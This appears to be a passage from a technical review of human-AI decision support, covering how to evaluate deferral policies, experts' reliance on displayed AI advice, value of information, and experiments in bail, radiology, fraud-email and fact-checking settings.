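People may behave differently when their decisions have consequences, which is a reason to randomise the display in live use. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did so at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge had to decide whether to release each arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. For a random subset of hearings, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history. In the interim data, which cover 1,891 hearings, the judge's decision matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time when it was not shown and 75.5% of the time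 when it was, but the judge's error rate did not measurably change.

The error rate is hard to measure here because the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If the judge requires bail, no one learns whether the person would have committed a crime if released without it. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomising whether the AI advice is displayed solves part of the problem. The invented figures below, per 1,000 hearings, illustrate how.

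| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then offended | 100 | 80 |
| Released, did not offend | 600 | 570 |
| Bail required | 300 | 350 |

The judge makes an error by releasing someone who then offends, or by requiring bail from someone who would not have offended. Let N be the number of people per 1,000 who would not offend if released. N is unknown, but randomisation makes it roughly equal in the two groups. With the recommendation hidden, the judge releases 100 people who offend and 600 who do not. The judge therefore requires bail from N − 600 people who would not have offended, and makes 100 + (N − 600) = N − 500 errors in total. With the recommendation shown, the judge releases 80 people who offend and 570 who do not, so the total is 80 + (N − 570) = N − 490. Neither error rate is known, but showing the recommendation adds about 10 errors per 1,000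 hearings whatever N is.

A deferral policy also needs to compare the advised judge with the algorithm alone, and here N doesn't fully cancel. In 7.4% of the hearings where the judge saw the recommendation, the judge required bail although the algorithm recommended release, so no one can tell which of them was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate only a range for the difference in errors. The range was still narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judge in two of three comparisons, those based on missed court dates and on new violent crime. Hospitals face a similar problem when a radiologist clears a patient and nobody orders the biopsy that would have shown whether that was right.

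Asking each person for an answer before and after the advice gives the adoption rates u and v directly. Each person serves as their own comparison, so differences between experts matter less. The method can also show who adopts advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with visual puzzles in which each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to an AI answer that contradicted the person's own.

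In one experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered before and after seeing the AI's prediction, and their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, a gain of about 13 points. In another, which used separate groups, people working without AI were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups that saw its prediction from the start were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, which is 29 to 36 points higher. The participants and the AI's accuracy differed between the two experiments, so this isn't a clean comparison. But the smaller gain in the first experiment is what one would expect if people are reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given.

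### Whether two-step answers carry over

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this reluctance directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional answer, then saw the AI's output and could revise their answer. The AI gave a confidence figure for each finding and put a red flag next to those at 60% or above.

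| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Jump in marking at the 60% flag threshold | 24 points | 11 points |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The accuracy figures cover only the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. The jump at the threshold is the most informative result. A finding with 61% confidence should look much like one with 59%, so a sudden rise in how often radiologists mark findings there is probably due to the flag. By this measure, the flag had about twice as much influence on radiologists who saw it from the start as on those who did not.

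Those who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. A developer who took u and v from these revisions would conclude that advice barely matters and that the unaided error rate is good enough. That conclusion could be badly wrong for a hospital that shows the prediction as soon as the image opens. Overall accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem, since it was 91% in one group and 90% in the other. Showing the AI's output at once helped where the AI was right and hurt where it was wrong, and the AI was right on 94% of findings. Among deferred cases, the AI would be wrong much more often.

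Some of these differences are uncertain because the study had only 19 radiologists. The difference between 71% and 65% passes only the lenient significance test that the researchers had chosen. For critical findings, which need immediate care, it shrank to 67% against 65%, so two-step answers may carry over better where experts are most careful. Earlier experiments with lay people gave mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had answered first, and another that found no such difference. Answering first also doesn't always make people resist advice. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment answered first too, but still adopted 64% of the right advice that contradicted them.

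Therefore, no fixed correction can convert two-step adoption rates into rates for advice shown immediately. If experts will have to record a first answer in daily use, the developer needs two-step data. Otherwise, the developer should measure error rates in the workflow the experts will use.

### When a comparison of displays is valid

Comparing the error rates of experts who saw advice with those of experts who didn't can mislead, even with the right workflow. Giacchetta and colleagues list the conditions under which the difference in error rates equals the value of information, and most of these conditions are easy to violate in practice.

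Whether advice is displayed must be effectively random, given what the records contain about the case. Suppose radiologists can choose when to open the AI's prediction. On the poorly exposed films from the earlier example, the radiologist is right 94% of the time when sure and 78% when unsure. If they open the prediction only when unsure and then follow the model, they are right on 85% of those films. The records would show 94% accuracy without advice and 85% with it, as though advice lowered accuracy by nine points, when it raised accuracy by seven points on the films where they used it. Time of day can also bias the comparison. If experts see advice mostly in the late morning, when Mou and colleagues report that radiologists' specificity is lower, the effect of tiredness will look like an effect of advice.

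Each display must also have a known, positive chance of appearing on every kind of case, a requirement called the coverage condition. A hospital that always hides predictions below 60% confidence has no data on how its experts would respond to them, and more records from the same system won't help. A deferral policy violates the condition more thoroughly on the cases it automates, because it records no human answers for them.

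The experts under each display must be comparable. If senior radiologists work alone while trainees see AI advice, the difference in error rates will mostly reflect experience. Random assignment made the groups comparable in the email data. For a set of noisy photographs, however, Giacchetta and colleagues had to combine unaided answers from one published study with advised answers from another. They consider the participants comparable because the two studies recruited similar people for the same task. This is plausible, but the design does not guarantee it.

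The display on one case also should not affect answers on another. A radiologist who sees predictions on half of their films and notices several mistakes may search more carefully on the other half too. That would lower the "unaided" error rate and make it a poor guide to how they would work without the AI. Wolczynski and colleagues found this kind of carry-over in their financial advice experiment. Assigning whole weeks or whole experts to one display reduces the problem, but leaves fewer independent comparisons.

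Finally, the true labels must not depend on what the advised expert said. Hospital records often break this condition, because the radiologist's report may be the only diagnosis on file. Suppose an advised radiologist errs on 21% of films, and later tests establish the truth for a random half of the films. If the radiologist's report counts as the truth for the other half, the radiologist's measured error rate is 10.5%. The model also looks better than it is, because when the radiologist adopts a wrong prediction and no later test follows, both count as right. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this by taking their labels from 10 to 13 other radiologists who had examined each image independently.

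Where the outcome involves a person's later behaviour, the analysis must assume that the person doesn't respond to the display. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that arrested people didn't know whether the judge had seen a recommendation. If a judge told someone that an algorithm had classified them as likely to offend, this might change what they did after release.

### Correcting for unequal chances of display

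The chance of seeing the prediction doesn't have to be the same for every case. A hospital might prefer to show predictions mainly on clear images, where it trusts the model more. As long as it records the chance it used for each case, it can correct for the imbalance with *inverse-probability weighting*, which divides each answer by the chance that the expert would see the display they saw. Over n cases, the estimated accuracy under display d is

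(1/n) · Σ 1{display d used} · 1{answer right} / (chance of display d)

If the expert had a 20% chance of seeing a particular display, the answer they gave after seeing it counts five times, because it represents that case and four similar ones on which the expert saw something else. The following figures are invented.

| | Clear images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Number of films | 500 | 500 |
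| Chance of showing the prediction | 80% | 20% |
| Right answers, prediction shown | 360 of 400 | 60 of 100 |
| Right answers, prediction hidden | 88 of 100 | 280 of 400 |

Across all images, accuracy was 84% (420 of 500 answers) with the prediction and 73.6% (368 of 500) without it. Advice seems to raise accuracy by more than ten points only because most of the advised answers were on clear images.

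Each right answer given with the prediction shown is weighted by 1/0.8 = 1.25 if the image is clear and by 1/0.2 = 5 if it is blurred. The weighted total is 360 × 1.25 + 60 × 5 = 750 out of 1,000, or 75%. For answers given without the prediction, the weights are swapped, and the total is 88 × 5 + 280 × 1.25 = 790 out of 1,000, or 79%. Advice therefore lowers accuracy by four points. If the model is right on 77% of these films and the policy treats them all as one kind of case, a policy based on the unweighted figure would send them to the advised expert, while one based on the weighted figure would correctly leave them to the model.

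The correction makes estimates less precise. Some of the 500 advised answers count four times as much as others, so together they give only about as much precision as 320 equally weighted answers. If the hospital had shown predictions on just 2% of blurred images, each of those answers would count 50 times, and a few lucky guesses could change the result. If it had never shown predictions on blurred images, there would be no advised answers on them to weight.

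### How many decisions a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether advice lowers accuracy from 80% to 75% on one kind of case. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, which means that the test wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and 80% power, which means that it detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of independent decisions needed under each display is

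n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal quantiles for the chosen significance level and power. With accuracies of 0.80 and 0.75, n is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100. Testing all four displays on three kinds of case would take about 13,000 decisions. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 80% versus 78%, takes about 6,500 decisions per display.

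Routing needs fewer, because it compares the advised expert with the model on the same cases. Only cases where exactly one of them is right affect the result. If q is the share of such cases and g is the gap in accuracy, the number needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (q − g²) / g²

When q is 15%, about 460 advised decisions are enough to detect a five-point gap. In the example of wrong deferral, q is also 15%, but the advised expert is only one point worse than the model. Detecting that gap would take nearly 12,000 decisions, which would hardly be worth the effort for such a small gain. A developer who wants to know how much the display itself reduces accuracy still has to compare displays.

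All these numbers are calculated as if decisions were independent, but decisions by the same expert are not. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start gave about 1,600 answers on flagged findings. If these answers were independent, the 71% figure would have a standard error of about 1 point. The researchers report 3 points, which is what about 230 independent answers would give. Recruiting more experts therefore usually helps more than collecting more answers from each.

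### What a working deferral system can show

Many organisations will already be running a deferral system before anyone measures the advised error rate. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows what these organisations can learn from the system's records.

If the system stores the model's prediction on every case, including deferred ones, developers can calculate the average effect of deferral by subtracting the model's accuracy from the experts' accuracy on deferred cases with known true labels. Multiplying this effect by the share of cases deferred gives the gain in team accuracy over full automation. For example, when a policy deferred about 10% of posts in a hate speech dataset, experts were 29.5 percentage points more accurate than the model on those posts, which adds about 3 points to team accuracy. Developers can also calculate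 the effect separately for different groups. On chest X-rays, deferring raised accuracy by up to 26.2 points for male patients, but the gains for female patients were smaller and could have been due to chance.

Those datasets contain stored human labels, so these numbers describe unaided experts. In a live system, the same subtraction uses answers that experts gave while seeing the real display. It therefore measures the advised expert's advantage, and would reveal a wrong deferral that the unaided error rate hid.

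When the model's predictions on deferred cases are unavailable, perhaps because a company won't share them with an outside auditor, Palomba and colleagues use a method called *regression discontinuity*, which compares cases just on either side of the deferral threshold. Most policies give each case a score and defer it if the score is high enough. Cases just below the threshold are nearly the same as those just above it, except that the model decides those below and the expert decides those above. If accuracy falls from 78% just below the threshold to 74% just above it, experts are four points worse than the model on these borderline cases, and the policy defers too many. The method assumes that neither the model's nor the expert's underlying accuracy would jump at the threshold for some other reason.

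Comparing the accuracy of experts and the model near the deferral threshold is a useful check on a policy fitted on unaided answers. If the threshold is optimal and there is no penalty for asking an expert, the two should be about equally accurate there. With a penalty of 0.02, the experts should be two percentage points more accurate. Any other gap means that moving the threshold would help, at least slightly. However, the method needs a lot of data near the threshold, and on the four real datasets that Palomba and colleagues tried, many of the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

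Neither method reveals much about the cases the model decides, because the records contain no human answers on them. If the system has used only one display, the records also can't show what would happen with a different one. Like most methods of this kind, both assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the result on another. Palomba and colleagues leave the influence of deferral on human behaviour to future work, but the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues suggests that an estimate for the current threshold may not hold once a developer changes that threshold.

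Random deferral would supply the missing data on automated cases, but Palomba and colleagues consider it impractical in deferral systems. This objection seems too strong for a small sample. A hospital could send one in a hundred automated films to a radiologist, with the usual display, and investigate any disagreement with the model. The radiologist's time would cost money, but the extra reading would be unlikely to harm a patient.

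### Why the estimates expire

An advised error rate applies to particular experts using a particular model through a particular interface, and it can become outdated if any of these changes. Replacing the model changes A and B. The developer can recalculate both by running the new model on old cases that have unaided answers, so those answers are worth keeping. The adoption rates, u and v, need a new experiment because experts may trust the new model more or less than the old one. A new interface does not affect A and B but can change u and v, as the red flags in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment suggest. A change in the experts can alter all four.

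An expert's accuracy can also change within a single session. Mou and colleagues found nine annotators in the CIFAR-10H image data who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their work. Ten points is twice the difference that the 1,100 decisions per display are meant to detect. For such annotators, an error rate averaged over the session would be too high at the start and too low at the end.

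Their policy depends on both the time and whether the expert's recent answers were right. On images, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators, it raised team accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points over a policy that ignored time. With the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers lowered team accuracy by less than 0.4 points, but feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

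The experiments on chest X-rays and hate speech used only simulated experts, and the researchers exaggerated the decline in the X-ray experiment to make the methods easier to tell apart. None of the annotators saw a prediction, so the results don't show whether adoption rates drift too. They may well, since a tired expert could find it easier to accept the model's answer than to check it.

Feedback on experts comes only from the cases they receive, so a policy that stops deferring to a tired radiologist yields no data to show when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check, and the same approach would keep estimates for each display up to date. But decisions accumulate slowly under a display that is rarely used. A hospital that defers 200 films of one kind each week and shows the prediction on half of them will have 1,100 decisions per display in 11 weeks.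 If it hides the prediction on only 5% of them, collecting 1,100 unaided decisions will take more than two years, and by then it may well have replaced the model.

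## Correcting the policy with separate error estimates for each display

The simplest way to correct the policy is to refit it on answers from experts who saw the advice. The training method can stay the same. In Mozannar and Sontag's loss, for example, m becomes the answer the expert gave with the prediction on screen, and the consistency guarantee then applies to experts who see the advice.

Refitting corrects the forecast and both kinds of routing mistake. In the earlier examples, the refitted policy leaves the wrongly deferred cases to the model and sends the wrongly automated ones to the expert.

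### Why a refit covers only one model and one display

Advised error rates can become outdated when the model or the interface changes, and so can a policy refitted on them. The stored answers also don't suit joint training, because each one is a response to a particular model's prediction and joint training keeps changing the model.

A new display can matter just as much, even with the same model. Giacchetta and colleagues analysed answers from people who sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories with help from a classifier. The advice was a *conformal prediction set*, a list of possible labels built to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. At 95%, the lists averaged 1.64 labels, and seeing them raised accuracy from 77.2% to 85.5%. At 99%, the lists averaged 6.05 labels, about a third of them contained all 16, and accuracy reached only 80.5%. With the same photographs and classifier,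 changing this frequency cut the gain from 8.3 points to 3.3. A policy refitted on answers to the short lists would overestimate people's accuracy by five points if the designer switched to the long ones.

Adding information to a prediction can also change how often people correct the model's mistakes. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked people whether emails were fraudulent. Some saw only the model's label, while others also saw which of six features the model had detected, such as time pressure. Overall accuracy was 81% with the label alone and 83% with the features, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on emails that the model got wrong, accuracy was 55% with the label alone and 68% with the features. An outdated estimate would be most harmful on these errors because deferred cases contain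 many of them.

Refitting is also limited because it changes only who decides, not the display, and more data can't fix this. In the example of wrong deferral, refitting recovers only one of the five points lost to the advice because it can't hide the prediction.

### Comparing three error rates

To add that option, the developer needs three error rates for each kind of case: the model's, the unaided expert's and the advised expert's. Write e_M(x), e₀(x) and e₁(x) for these, c for the cost of asking the expert, and k for any extra cost of displaying the advice, such as the time it takes to read. The expected losses are

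- model decides: e_M(x)
- expert decides without advice: e₀(x) + c
- expert decides with advice: e₁(x) + c + k

The best choice is the one with the smallest value. The table applies this rule to the two earlier examples, with c = 0.02 and k = 0.

| | Example of wrong deferral | Example of wrong automation |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Expert decides without advice | 0.18 | 0.22 |
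| Expert decides with advice | 0.23 | 0.156 |
| Result of the policy fitted on unaided answers, with advice on display | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Result of the refitted policy, with advice on display | 0.20 | 0.156 |
| Result of the three-way rule | 0.18 | 0.156 |

Each additional display, such as a notice of deferral, adds one more loss to the comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the same three arrangements for bail decisions. They also derive rules for when to show a judge the recommendation and when to follow it.

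If the error rates are known exactly, the three-way rule can't do worse than the refitted policy. In practice they are estimates, and the smallest of several estimates is likely to be too low. For example, if all three options have the same true loss and each estimate has an independent standard error of 2 points, the smallest estimate will be about 1.7 points too low on average. The developer should therefore measure the finished policy's accuracy on new cases rather than rely on the estimates used to choose it.

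### Deciding when to show the advice

The choice between hiding and showing the advice depends on the value of information, which is the difference between two of these error rates:

VoI(x) = e₀(x) − e₁(x)

One shortcut is to show the advice wherever the AI is likely to be more accurate than the person. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested a policy of this kind with 1,096 people, who each assessed 50 defendants and estimated each one's risk of violating the terms of release. The policy revealed an algorithm's risk score only when the score was predicted to be more accurate than the person's own initial estimate. According to Giacchetta and colleagues, this improved people's predictions compared with always showing the score.

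The shortcut can fail if people use advice badly. Suppose the model is right on 84% of cases and the expert on 80%, with only the model right on 14% (A) and only the expert right on 10% (B). If the expert adopts 20% of the right advice in A and 50% of the wrong advice in B, showing the advice lowers their accuracy to 77.8%, even though the model is more accurate than the expert. The value of information is negative here because it accounts for how the expert uses the advice.

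Giacchetta and colleagues build their policy on this quantity. Let d(x) be 1 if the policy shows the advice and 0 if it hides it. The average error is then

E[e₀(x)] − E[d(x) · VoI(x)]

The policy can't change the left-hand term, so it should show the advice where the value of information is largest. If it may do so on at most a share B of cases (a budget, unrelated to the B above), the best policy sets a threshold. It shows the advice when VoI(x) is at least

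λ = max(0, the value that a share B of cases exceed)

For example, if the budget is 30% and the value of information exceeds 4 points on exactly 30% of cases, the threshold is 4 points. If the value of information is positive on only 20% of cases, the threshold is zero and a third of the budget is unused. A threshold of 4 points has the same effect as a display cost k of 0.04 in the three-way rule.

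### Estimating the value class by class

No one can observe the value of information on a single case, because a person either sees the advice or doesn't. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore estimate the two error rates separately and subtract one from the other. They also split each rate by the true label y:

e_d(x) = Σ P(y | x) · P(m ≠ y | x, y, d)

The sum runs over all possible labels, and d is now the display. One network estimates the probability of each label. For each display, another network estimates how often people would err if a given label were the true one.

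An invented example shows why the split matters. Suppose that, on a certain kind of email, unaided people miss 40% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flag 10% of the legitimate ones. With advice, they miss 20% and wrongly flag 15%. If 30% of the emails are fraudulent, advice lowers the overall error rate from 19% to 16.5%. If only 10% are fraudulent, it raises the overall error rate from 13% to 15.5%. People respond to the advice in the same way in both cases, but whether it helps depends on the share of emails that are fraudulent.

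In simulated data, the class-by-class estimator outperformed two simpler ones at every budget. With real human answers, the results were less clear. A single network that took the display as an input estimated that advice would help on almost every email, so it showed nearly all of the advice. A pair of networks without the class split did slightly better than the class-by-class estimator on emails with a large budget and on images with a small one. The evidence for estimating error separately for the two displays is therefore stronger than for splitting by class.

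### How much harm a wrong estimate can do

The limit that Giacchetta and colleagues prove on the harm from showing advice in the wrong places has a simple form. If the policy shows advice on a share b of cases, with threshold λ, and its estimates of the value of information have a root-mean-square error of δ, the average error rises by at most

√b · δ − λb

Estimation errors can do harm only in cases where the policy shows the advice. The left-hand term is the worst case, in which all the estimation error falls on those cases and is equally large on each. The other term is a safety margin, because the policy shows advice only when the estimated gain is at least λ.

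With b at 25%, δ at 4 points and a threshold of zero, this gives the limit of 2 points mentioned earlier. A threshold of 3 points lowers the limit to 1.25 points, and a threshold of 8 points rules out any harm. A similar bound compares the learned policy with the best possible one. If both show advice on 25% of cases, the learned policy's error rate is at most about 2.8 points higher than the best policy's.

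A developer can't easily calculate these limits, because δ depends on the true values that the policy estimates. The formula is more useful for showing that when the estimates are rough, the policy should display advice only where the estimated gain is large.

### Results on emails and noisy images

Giacchetta and colleagues tested the policy on the fraud emails and noisy photographs described earlier, using recorded answers from people who had seen advice and people who hadn't.

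| | Advice never shown | Advice always shown | Best result with selective display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 79% | 76% | 81%, with a budget of 30% |
| Noisy images | 77% | 85% | 86%, with a budget of 90% |

On emails, advice did harm on average, but the learned policy identified some cases where it seemed to help. A simpler policy that showed advice on the emails that were hardest for a classifier never did better than showing none, so difficulty is a poor guide to where advice helps. With large budgets, the learned policy did slightly worse than never showing advice, which is consistent with the bound.

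The gains from selecting cases are small. The two-point gain on emails is about four of the 200 test emails, and the one-point gain on images is two or three of the 241 test images. The reported confidence intervals cover only the variation between training runs on a fixed test set, and the best of nine budgets was chosen using the test results. The difference on images between never and always showing advice is much larger, at eight points.

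Whether advice helps can also depend on which cases the researchers choose. Bogani and colleagues' experiment used 30 emails, picked partly for their difficulty, and the model was right on eight of the ten that each person saw. Showing the label raised accuracy from 76% to 81% on these emails, but advice lowered accuracy on the larger set of 1,000 emails.

### When people know that a policy chose the advice

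Stored answers can't show how people react to a policy that gives them advice on some cases and not on others. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore ran two user studies, one on emails with 272 people and one on images with 273. Each person classified 20 items and could receive advice on a maximum of either 6 or 14 of them. The learned policy decided when to give advice for about half of the participants, and the rest requested it themselves.

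On images, accuracy was 80% when the policy chose and 77% when people chose, a statistically significant difference. On emails, it was 82% and 83%, with no detectable difference. The result on images doesn't show that the policy chose better cases, because the policy also gave more advice. People who could request advice on 14 images asked for it on 6 on average, whereas the policy gave it on all 14. The studies also had no group that always or never received advice, so they don't test the pattern in the table above.

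People were less willing to follow advice they hadn't asked for. On emails, their answers matched the advice 85% of the time when the policy supplied it, compared with 96% when they had requested it. On images, the figures were 91% and 93%. An advised error rate can therefore depend on whether people asked for the advice as well as on what it contains. A developer who estimates this rate from people who always see advice may need to check it again once the policy is running.

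### Adding automation

The human always decides in Giacchetta and colleagues' setting, so a developer who wants a deferral policy has to include the model's own error rate and apply the three-way rule. This can change the result considerably, because the cases where advice helps most are often ones the model could decide alone.

One of their calculations illustrates this by replacing the participant's answer with the model's wherever the policy had shown advice. This creates a simple deferral policy in which the model decides the cases that would have come with advice and people decide the rest without it. Accuracy rose from 82% to 85% on emails and from 80% to 82% on images, although the increase on images could be due to chance. The email advice was right about 94% of the time on the cases the policy selected, so people mostly lost accuracy by not following it.

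Full automation is an even harder benchmark to beat. The advised answers on the photographs come from *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), whose classifier alone was right on 84.8% of images. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) reports a similar 84.6%. People who always saw the advice were right on 85.5%, so the eight-point gain brought them roughly level with the classifier. On emails, Bogani and colleagues' model was right on 92.3% of its test set. If the model behind the stored email advice was nearly as accurate on those emails, automating all of them would have been more accurate than using any of the displays.

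### One curve for assisted accuracy

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) included automation from the start in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the earlier experiment with radiologists. The paper's method applies to questions with two possible answers, and its latest version, from August 2026, tests the method on true-or-false statements.

The AI gives each statement a probability θ of being true. These probabilities are *calibrated*, so 70% of the statements rated at 70% are true. V(θ) is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing θ, which equals one minus the three-way rule's advised error rate at that θ. The paper calls V a *sufficient statistic* because, under one assumption, a designer needs no other information about human behaviour to find the best policy.

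The assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the display words it or whether it describes a single statement or the average of a group. Hiding the assessment then amounts to telling people only what share of their statements are true. If that share is 57%, their accuracy without individual assessments will be V(0.57). The designer can therefore use answers from advised people to predict accuracy without advice, and how that accuracy will change as the policy sends people different statements.

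If the AI decides alone, it picks the more probable answer and is right with probability max(θ, 1 − θ). The designer finds the best policy by comparing this with the curve V(θ) and automating wherever the AI is more accurate. A perfect reasoner who saw θ would be at least as accurate as the AI, so unless there is a penalty for asking a person, automation is useful only because people don't make full use of the assessment.

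The other step is to decide what to show on the remaining statements. The best choice depends on the curve's shape. In the experiment, people were right 73% of the time when they saw an assessment of 24% and 79% of the time when they saw 81%, which averages 76% for equal numbers of each. If people saw only the average assessment of 52.5%, the curve predicts that they would be right about 63% of the time. Showing the exact assessments is better because the curve is *convex*, meaning that it bends upwards, so accuracy at the average assessment is never above the average of the accuracies at the exact assessments. Where a curve bends the other way, perhaps because confident advice makes people much less careful, hiding some of the detail is better.

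### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used 41,969 statements based on Wikipedia, of which 65.4% were true. GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, assessed the statements without internet access. Participants could search the web and earned more if they were accurate.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's assessment every time. They were right on 73.5% of statements, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but which of them was more accurate depended on the assessment. At an assessment of 50%, where the AI could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. When the assessment was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had copied the AI. The best policy was therefore to automate these statements and send the rest to people along with the assessment.

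The researchers used the curve to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested the policies on 2,000 new people, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy. They had specified the policies in advance in a 2024 amendment to their pre-analysis plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
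| Automate confident cases, show the assessment on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, hide the assessment on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three average assessments | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without an assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points. Only four of them test the curve on a new policy, because the third row repeats the first stage with different people. The two policies with automation are also easier to predict, because more than half of their statements were automated. The researchers calculated the AI's accuracy on those statements, so an error in predicted human accuracy shrinks by more than half in the total.

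The policy with three average assessments provides a stricter test because the researchers could check each assessment separately. The table compares the groups at either end with what a standard deferral policy would have assumed from unaided answers.

| Assessment on display | Unaided accuracy | Predicted from the curve | Measured with the display | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 61% | 73% | 73% | 76% |
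| 81% | 74% | 79% | 78% | 81% |

The unaided figures are 12 and 4 points too low, while the curve is almost exactly right. The usual method, which fits the policy on the unaided figures, therefore distorts the forecast badly. It would still choose the right decider for both groups, because the AI is more accurate than people are, with or without advice.

### Where the assumption can fail

The curve's largest error was for people without an assessment, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. This is probably because statements on which the AI is confident also tend to be easier for people. A person who sees only the overall share of true statements can still recognise the easy ones, so their accuracy differs from their accuracy on statements where the AI gives a probability equal to that share.

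This problem grows with the overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's. In the extreme case, they have exactly the same evidence, and the person sees only the AI's average for a group of statements, which is 50%. If the AI put the true half at 100% and the false half at 0%, the person will get every statement right. If it put every statement at 50%, the person can only guess and will get about half right. In the experiment, the correlation between people's unaided assessments and the AI's was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. A radiologist and an AI that use the same X-ray probably overlap much more, so a hospital should measure unaided accuracy directly instead of inferring it from the curve.

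The basic curve also treats all cases with the same assessment alike. Among cases with a 60% assessment, an expert may be much better than the AI on one kind and no better on another. A developer can fit a separate curve for each kind, but this needs more data. The researchers tried separate policies for groups of people, such as those who had understood the instructions well or badly, but this raised predicted accuracy by half a point at most.

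### What advice adds once automation is allowed

In the fact-checking experiment, seeing the AI assessment raised people's accuracy by about 3.5 points when they had to decide everything. Once the policy automated the confident cases, showing the assessment on the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Hiding it also saved some time. People averaged 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the assessment displayed. If automated statements count as taking no time, the average fell to 20 seconds with automation and the assessment, and to 16 seconds with automation alone, partly because the policy without the assessment automated slightly more statements.

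The eight-point gain in accuracy from advice on the images doesn't necessarily contradict this. It compares people with advice to people without it when both groups decided every case, so the matching figure from the fact-checking experiment is 3.5 points, not 0.2. No one has reported what accuracy on the images would be if the classifier decided the cases it was sure of and people judged the rest, with or without advice. Since the classifier alone was nearly as accurate as people with advice, much of the eight-point gain could probably come from automation instead of advice.

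There is still good reason to expect advice to be more useful on the images. An unsure AI gives people little information when there are two possible answers, because its assessment is near 50%, but with 16 possible answers an unsure classifier can still rule out most of them. About a third of the short lists contained more than one label, and a person who can't decide between a dog, a bear and a cat may be helped by learning that the classifier has ruled out the bear. A deferral policy would send the cases where the classifier is unsure to people, so advice could add something there that automation can't. The finding that advice adds almost nothing is best read as applying to two-answer questions with an AI whose probabilities are calibrated.

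Calibration may also explain why showing the assessment did no detectable harm in the fact-checking experiment, while showing predictions lowered accuracy on deferred wildlife photographs. The fact-checkers saw a number close to 50% and could tell that it was of little use. The people judging the photographs could not see how uncertain the prediction was, unless it came with a deferral notice.

Overstating the AI's confidence improved accuracy in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment, but it looks less promising over time. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculated that a designer who expected people to take exaggerated figures at face value would forecast 74.7% accuracy without automation. If people learned what the figures really meant, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted with honest figures.

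### Replacing the model without a new experiment

If people respond to a stated probability the same way whichever AI it comes from, the curve remains valid when the developer replaces the model. This would avoid the main drawback of refitting. The developer then needs only the new model's calibrated assessments, which show how many cases fall in each part of the curve.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky made this calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with internet access. It was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements, and some of its apparent errors came from wrong or ambiguous labels. The best policy sends 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and its advantage over full automation fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. For each statement that people judge, the average advantage fell from about 5 points to about 3, so even a modest cost of asking them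 would remove most of the benefit. If people had to decide every statement with the assessment on display, the predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than the model's accuracy alone.

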